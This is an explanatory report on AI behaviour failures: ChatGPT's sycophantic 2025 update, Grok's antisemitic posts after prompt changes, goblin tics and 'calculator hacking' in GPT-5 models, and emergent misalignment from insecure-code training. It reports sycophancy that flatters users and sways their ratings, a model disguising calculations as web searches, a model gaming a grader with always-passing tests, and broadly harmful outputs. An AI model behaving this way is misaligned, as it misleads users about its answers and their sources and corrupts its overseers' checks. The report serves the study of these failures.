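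- A user is furious with his manager and wants to resign tonight. The chatbot praises his self-respect and urges him to send the letter.

The poet may be embarrassed later, but the other two could lose a friend or a job. People who ask for advice when they are upset may be about to act on it, and the chatbot has heard only their side. OpenAI mentioned concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

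### The cause OpenAI gave

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory (information ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations), along with more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

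An example with invented numbers shows how a third signal can have this effect. A user plans to leave a steady job and spend all her savings on a candle shop. A candid answer suggests that she sell some candles first, while a flattering one praises her courage and tells her to go ahead. The new signal gets 40% of the total weight, and the weights of the two old signals shrink in proportion.

| Signal | Weight before | Weight after | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
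|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows written principles | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Clear writing | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| User ratings | – | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Total before** | | | **0.80** | **0.50** |
| **Total after** | | | **0.60** | **0.66** |

The candid answer wins easily under the first two signals but loses once user ratings are included. The signal for written principles still has the largest weight and favours the candid answer, but it no longer determines the result.

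Testing each change separately can miss a problem like this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes would cut that lead by 0.12. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.08, but with both it loses by 0.04.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would be the most direct test of the signal's effect. The evidence on memory is even weaker. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

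The company's two accounts also differ slightly. In the first, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and presents thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it says the update introduced a new reward signal based on those ratings. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years.

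### Why the update passed its tests

Offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, including those that tested its behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Under OpenAI's written principles, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

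Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results from its other tests and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it also relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to rate flattering answers more highly, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and an A/B test that counts their ratings then makes the model look better.

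Researchers had already warned about training models on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported simulations in which models trained this way learned to manipulate users into giving positive ratings. It added that standard evaluations might not detect the manipulation.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

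### Why ratings reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing human ratings, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

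A slight preference of this kind can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward without moving the model too far from its starting point. The probability of an answer *y* after training is proportional to:

*π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) · e<sup>*β r*(*y*)</sup>

Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the answer's probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly training shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. Suppose that before training, the model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, the model will agree 40% of the time after training with *β* = 1, 65% with *β* = 2 and 83% with *β* = 3. If agreeing earns one point less, the rate will fall to 8% with *β*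 = 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models, which score answers by predicted human preference, favour sycophancy. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, and for each question a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured the mistake and reduced it on the others.

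Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that shared mistakes matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users rating answers to their own questions.

Other evidence suggests that raters' overall preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so they separated valid claims from invalid ones in three large collections of ratings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

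| Collection | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, judging as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was two equally agreeable answers. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits the suspicion about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in their questions and instructions. None includes ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

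Automated judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model using instructions for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. It wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. Values chosen at random had mixed effects.

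### Sycophancy in later models

The same researchers tested whether information about a user makes models more sycophantic, which is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

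UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and about eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement.

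Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared models' personal advice with human judgements because there were no set correct answers to check it against. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The Decoder reports that the rates for the 11 models tested were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

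### Effects on users

For a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and was instructed either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them. People who received endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more likely to want to use the chatbot again. In a separate experiment, giving the chatbot a warm tone did not change these judgements about the conflict.

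The other chatbot disapproved of users, so some of the difference may come from its criticism rather than from the flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by including a neutral chatbot. In this three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic version reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

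In another of their experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to keep using, often because they felt it understood them best. Users may not realise they are choosing a sycophantic chatbot. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues, who found that people are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

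Cheng and colleagues cite reports that link sycophantic chatbots to much more serious harm, namely delusions, self-harm and suicide. These include coverage of a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and ChatGPT. The experiments can't establish whether the lawsuit's allegations are true, because the researchers designed them to keep the risk to participants low and measured attitudes and intentions rather than serious harm. They also used chatbots with special instructions, not the April update, so the harm that update did in its few days of use remains unmeasured.

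## Grok's antisemitic posts after an instruction change in July 2025

OpenAI's April update changed ChatGPT's weights, but editing the system prompt alone can also change a chatbot's behaviour. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed a few lines of old instructions that had accidentally returned to the live system. In May, an unapproved edit to the prompt had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes.

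xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, is Elon Musk's AI company. Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he saw as left-leaning. X users can put a question to Grok by tagging its account in a post. It replies in public, and the earlier posts in the thread can influence its answer.

### What Grok posted

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt over that weekend. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as there was good evidence for them.

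By Sunday, Grok was repeating an old antisemitic claim. When a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, Grok pointed to Jewish executives, according to the Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. eWeek notes that in June, Grok had called claims of Jewish control of the media antisemitic.

The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account with a Jewish surname had insulted children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok replied that people with such surnames repeatedly appeared in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in another reply it recommended the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. Other posts insulted politicians in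 Poland and Turkey, and a Turkish court ordered the chatbot to be blocked.

xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time that day and began deleting the posts. It released a new model, Grok 4, the next day, as it had planned before the incident.

### The instructions xAI blamed

On 12 July, xAI explained that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated some of the software that prepares Grok's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that the update added "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning ones the company had stopped using. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours.

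xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three of the restored instructions:

- Speak bluntly, even if that offends people who value political correctness.
- Work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in the reply.
- Reply just like a human, keep it engaging, and do not repeat what the post already says.

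Each of these lines might seem harmless in a friendly thread, but in a hateful one, matching the tone means writing something hateful, and the instruction about giving offence weakens the usual reason to decline. According to xAI, the lines made Grok put engaging the user above its core values and reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in the thread. The restored text also told Grok to be truth-seeking and neutral, but it did not specify which instruction should take priority if two conflicted.

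xAI kept changing the prompt over the following week:

| Date in 2025 | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Be "extremely skeptical" |
| 4–6 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased, and do not avoid politically incorrect claims |
| Night of 7 July to afternoon of 8 July | Old lines return: do not fear giving offence, match the tone, reply like a human |
| After the posts | xAI removes the old lines and the permission to be politically incorrect |
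| 11 July | Be more independent, and do not blindly trust the mainstream media |
| 15 July | xAI restores the permission to be politically incorrect |

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the New York Times analysis that reported the last two changes. However, BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI removed the permission from Grok 4's prompt in mid-July. The two reports may describe different prompts, since The Decoder found that Grok 4's prompt still contained the permission after xAI removed it from Grok 3's. In its fix, xAI deleted the instruction to match the tone of a thread but kept telling Grok to distrust the media.

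### What outsiders could check

Users saved screenshots of many posts before xAI deleted them, and the published prompt recorded the changes of 4–6 July. The time of the shutdown is also consistent with Czopek's report that Grok's account called its earlier posts an unacceptable error at around 6 p.m. Eastern time (3 p.m. Pacific).

Outsiders could not inspect the faulty update or repeat the ablations, and xAI did not publish the results. In May, xAI had promised to let the public review every change to the prompt, but Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of Grok's published prompts. He attributes the omission to the company's practice of updating the public copy by hand.

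The gap may have an innocent explanation, since xAI only began publishing the prompts in May 2025 and any line dropped before then would not be in the record. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first published version described Grok as "extremely skeptical", a phrase that also appears in the restored text. This makes it more likely that the text was an old Grok prompt, but it does not show how the text got back into the live system.

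A bigger problem for xAI's account is that Grok made its claim about Jewish executives at least a day before the update of 7 July, so the old lines can't have caused it. That weekend's published instructions, or some other part of the improvement Musk had announced, may have done so. xAI's explanation is plausible for the posts of 8 July but doesn't cover everything Grok posted that week.

Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the leading questions in several exchanges, although the user who asked about a 20th-century figure had not mentioned Hitler. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model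 that a company adapts into a product. But xAI stated the same day that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

Both statements could be partly right. The old lines may have triggered the posts, but Grok could produce antisemitic memes only because it had learned them in training.

Grok also matches users' tone when nothing has gone wrong with its prompt. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three people read all 366 and found two common patterns, in which either a user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had picked up a user's profanity and slang.

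The classifier found no attacks on people's identity, even though the collection covers July. Grok's posts about Jewish surnames were such attacks, so the collection probably lacks them. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, and they treat 0.09% as a minimum.

### The edit in May

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa organises or tolerates the mass killing of its white farmers. When one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok replied about "white genocide" and did not mention baseball.

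xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* adds that it had bypassed the company's normal code review. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording. When users asked Grok, it answered that it had instructions to treat the claim as real and to raise it even in unrelated replies. That would explain the baseball answer, but a chatbot can easily invent an account of its own instructions.

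In a similar incident in February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and said that Musk was not involved.

The July posts are a better example of unexpected behaviour by a model than these two earlier cases, in which Grok apparently did what its instructions said. If xAI's account is true, the company was surprised in those cases because an employee had changed the instructions. xAI wrote the July instructions itself, although it did not mean them to be active. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler, and Grok took a general permission to offend much further than the company intended.

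A few days after the May edit, Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit had caused this.

### How a few lines can change so much

A language model can portray many characters without any change to its weights. Marks and colleagues proposed that a prompt works partly as evidence about which character is speaking. Post-training makes a helpful assistant by far the most likely character, but the model can still portray the others.

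Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how small cues can add up:

odds after = odds before × *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × …

Each *r* is how many times more likely a piece of text is to come before a provocateur's reply than before an assistant's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a provocateur start at 1 to 999. Each of the three old lines has *r* = 5, so together they multiply to 125, and a hateful thread has *r* = 20.

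| Input | Odds of a provocateur | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, ordinary thread | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| Normal prompt, hateful thread | 20 : 999 | 2% |
| Old lines, ordinary thread | 125 : 999 | 11% |
| Old lines, hateful thread | 2,500 : 999 | 71% |

Real models do not follow this formula exactly, and the cues are not independent, but the example shows how instructions could do limited damage in most threads and severe damage in a few. Each hateful reply Grok posted also became part of the thread and could make further hateful replies more likely. The same feedback may have affected Bing's chatbot in long conversations.

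xAI itself uses prompts to create characters. 404 Media found the instructions for several Grok personas on the chatbot's website, including a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". In contrast to a harmful character that comes from training on bad examples, one that comes from a prompt should mostly disappear when the company deletes the text.

The New York Times ran the closest thing to an outside experiment, putting 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

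The prompts steered the model only crudely. According to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right by 11 July, but about a third had moved to the left. The questions came from an opinion survey, so the experiment does not show how much the old prompt lines contributed to the posts about Hitler.

A hint about who is asking can change a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models that normally answered political questions more like Democrats than Republicans. When the prompt said the user was conservative, this lean largely disappeared, and in several cases it reversed. Saying the user was progressive changed almost nothing, perhaps because the models were already answering as if to a progressive user.

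### Whether the company's choices explain it

Critics held xAI responsible. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that chatbots like Grok reflect their creators. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had been asking since shortly after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with its answers for political reasons.

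The best evidence for the view that xAI chose Grok's political slant is a series of changes that followed Musk's public complaints. For example, when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises (WUSF, 2025).

It is weaker evidence about the posts praising Hitler, which xAI stopped within a day and apologised for. The company may not have wanted those posts, but it had written the instructions it blamed, left them in its code after it stopped using them, and chosen a persona close to the one that produced the posts. In June, Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training Grok, and many of the replies were false. No public evidence shows whether xAI had trained the model on those replies by July.

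Some of Grok's behaviour matched no instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI responded by changing the prompt again to require independent analysis.

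Outside researchers have begun to develop ways of detecting political steering. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes an auditing method that researchers tested by rewriting Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long commercial prompts as well as short artificial ones.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. Grok 3 rarely took a position on abortion when first asked, while the newer model was more willing to answer conservatives. Grok was the only system tested whose answers about gun control shifted to match what users had revealed about their views on abortion. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI intended the change between the two versions or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

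## Goblin metaphors and false searches in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

xAI could change Grok's behaviour by deleting lines from its prompt. A habit that training has put into a model's weights is harder to remove. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style. GPT-5.1 also had a fault that users were much less likely to notice: it did sums in its web browser and presented them as searches.

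### Tracing the goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. The check found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming. By March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4, some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI investigated again.

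The first clue was that the words clustered in answers to users who had selected Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

Nerdy's prompt includes instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. These could by themselves explain some of the goblins, but not why they seemed to become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. Staff used the coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Comparing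 outputs for the same task matters because a fantasy story is more likely to include creatures than a spreadsheet formula is, and may also be scored differently.

The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored outputs with creature words higher than those without. This figure doesn't show how strong the preference was, and it may have been small in each dataset. The reward may also have been responding to a playful style rather than to the words themselves, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Scoring the same answer before and after replacing "goblin" with a plainer word would distinguish the two explanations. Training would affect the model similarly in either case, because it reinforces the whole answer, including the creature words.

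The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from answers without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To illustrate with invented numbers, if goblins went from 2% of Nerdy answers to 8%, they might have gone from 0.05% of other answers to 0.2%, a fourfold increase in each. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

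This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for the sycophantic update of April 2025, because it includes comparisons from inside the training process. However, it does not include a second model trained in the same way without the Nerdy reward.

### When a habit leaves its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some habits that a model learns under one system prompt spread to others. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always contained the word "goblin". Each training run used one system prompt, and the researchers then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. They tested 15 training prompts and four behaviours (goblins, sycophancy, reward hacking and unusually short reasoning) on both models, which gave 120 trained models.

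After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When the training prompt described a distinctive character, the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt. The proposed explanation is that a model's default assistant persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt close to that default would therefore change behaviour under other prompts too, while training under a distant one would mostly change behaviour under that prompt.

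To test this, Zhao and colleagues measured, before any training, how far each prompt shifted the model's activations from their default state. The larger the shift, the more the habit tended to stay with its prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also replaced the trained model's activations with the untrained model's at selected points in the input. Doing this at the system prompt removed much of the goblin habit when it was narrow, but when it was broad, the replacement was effective at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same under every prompt.

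One result does not fit easily with OpenAI's account. Goblins were largely confined to answers given under a prompt called Playful Mentor, whose name suggests that it resembles Nerdy. Their rate under that prompt was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others. In a further test, the researchers brought Playful Mentor closer to the default by training the model to give its ordinary answers under that prompt before any goblin training. This reduced the gap for sycophancy from 26 points to 6, but the gap for goblins only from 62 to 51.

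Earlier training may explain why the goblin habit spread to other prompts more easily in OpenAI's models. When a model had first learned the habit under the default prompt, training it again under another prompt left a gap between prompts of only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. This is partly to be expected, since the model already mentioned goblins everywhere. But goblin training under the default prompt also made sycophancy spread more when the model learned it later, reducing the gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. Companies train their models in many stages, so a single run on a small model may understate how widely a habit can spread.

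These experiments taught the habit through examples, whereas OpenAI's models acquired theirs through rewards. Zhao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using programming problems and a grader that accepted a test function written by the model. Qwen learned to submit wrong solutions along with a test that always passed. After training with a "Programmer" prompt, it did this in 50% of answers with that prompt and in 54% with a prompt that expressly forbade it.

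The same paper's remedy is to penalise any change in the model's answers under a reference prompt, usually the default one, while training it under another. On the programming problems, this cut cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. When the model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

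### Training on the model's own outputs

OpenAI thinks a second process helped the goblins along. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. The model produces the tic more often during training.
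4. Developers use some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model imitates the examples and produces the tic more readily still.

At step 4 the habit no longer depends on the reward, since the model will copy mentions of goblins in example answers, wherever those mentions came from. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with related tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

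An example with invented numbers shows how a small preference grows. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers contain a goblin. In each round of training, the reward multiplies the odds of a goblin by 1.2, and the resulting outputs become examples for the next round. The first round raises the share from 0.1% to 0.12%, or two more answers in 10,000, which nobody would notice. The last column shows what happens if the developers remove the preference after round 20 but keep training on the model's outputs.

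| Round | Preference in every round | Preference removed after round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 19% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 60% | 3.7% |

Removing the preference stops the growth, but the model keeps copying goblins from the examples at the rate it had reached. To lower that rate, the developers must also remove examples that contain goblins. Deleting nine in ten of them after round 20 would reduce the rate to about 0.4%.

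The last column is based on the assumption that a model trained on its own outputs reproduces a habit exactly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When the models were trained by imitation alone, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In the version where models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew clearly in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one case, the superstitious trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded when it had learned from 26.

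Repeated preference training, by contrast, made traits grow reliably, sometimes to an extreme. In this training, the model learned to favour its own most recent outputs over those of the original model, and each round continued from the weights of the last. When Roe and colleagues restarted every round from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. This suggests that the Nerdy reward did most to increase the goblin habit, while the reused outputs did more to preserve it and carry it to new models. OpenAI has not measured the two effects separately.

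### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which showed that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

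In Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The public learned of the instruction because OpenAI posts Codex's files on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported. OpenAI has also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

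*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to mention goblins in single-message chats, with and without the Codex prompt. This is weak evidence against the habit, because if 1% of answers mentioned a goblin, someone who asked 50 questions would have a 60% chance of seeing none.

### Searches that were sums

GPT-5.1 sometimes used ChatGPT's browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour measured in the GPT-5 series and was the only new kind identified in the ChatGPT conversations analysed from August 2025 to March 2026.

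In an invented example, a user asks what a phone contract would cost over two years at today's prices. The model takes a monthly price of £25 from its training data, enters 24 × 25 in the browser tool, gets 600, and answers as if it had checked the current price online. The multiplication is right, but the price may be a year out of date, and the answer gives the user a false reason to trust that price.

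OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a bug in training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If the reward depends only on whether the model used the browser, a calculation earns as much as a careful search and takes less work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a further advantage, since a calculation returns no sources that the answer may then have to cite.

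There is less evidence for this cause than for the cause of the goblin metaphors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, class calculator hacking as reward hacking, but they studied how often it occurred and did not test what produced it. They found 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's forecast had missed this rise. A bug confined to GPT-5.1's training would not explain why the rate later tripled. One guess is that reusing older models' outputs kept the behaviour going, as it seems to have done with the goblin metaphors.

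Both rewards appear to have favoured a feature that often accompanies what the builders wanted. Whimsical metaphors often go with a playful style, and browser use often goes with research. A stray goblin does little harm, and it is easy to see and to track with a simple word count. Calculator hacking misleads the user about where an answer came from, and the answer can look normal. Users complained about the goblins, but someone who receives a plausible figure, apparently backed by a search, has no reason to complain. To measure calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues had another model read each conversation together with the chain of thought, which ChatGPT's users can't see in full.

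## Training on one bad habit that made models broadly harmful

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread to prompts where nobody had rewarded it, but the behaviour itself stayed the same. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. Many groups have reproduced the effect, but they disagree about its cause.

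### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley's team fine-tuned finished models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

The researchers then asked the models open questions on other subjects, such as how to make money quickly or what they would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

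Only some of the answers were harmful, and the share depends on the model, the questions and how the answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that scores for identical answers change substantially when the judge or cut-off changes, so percentages from separate studies are hard to compare.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and the harmful answers did not appear. In the other, they kept the insecure code from the main experiment but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly harmful either, so the code alone could not be the cause. They suggested that the effect depends on what an answer implies about the assistant, since secretly adding a flaw to a user's program suggests bad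 intentions in a way that giving a teacher flawed code on request does not.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, mentions a pre-publication survey of experts that showed the result was highly unexpected.

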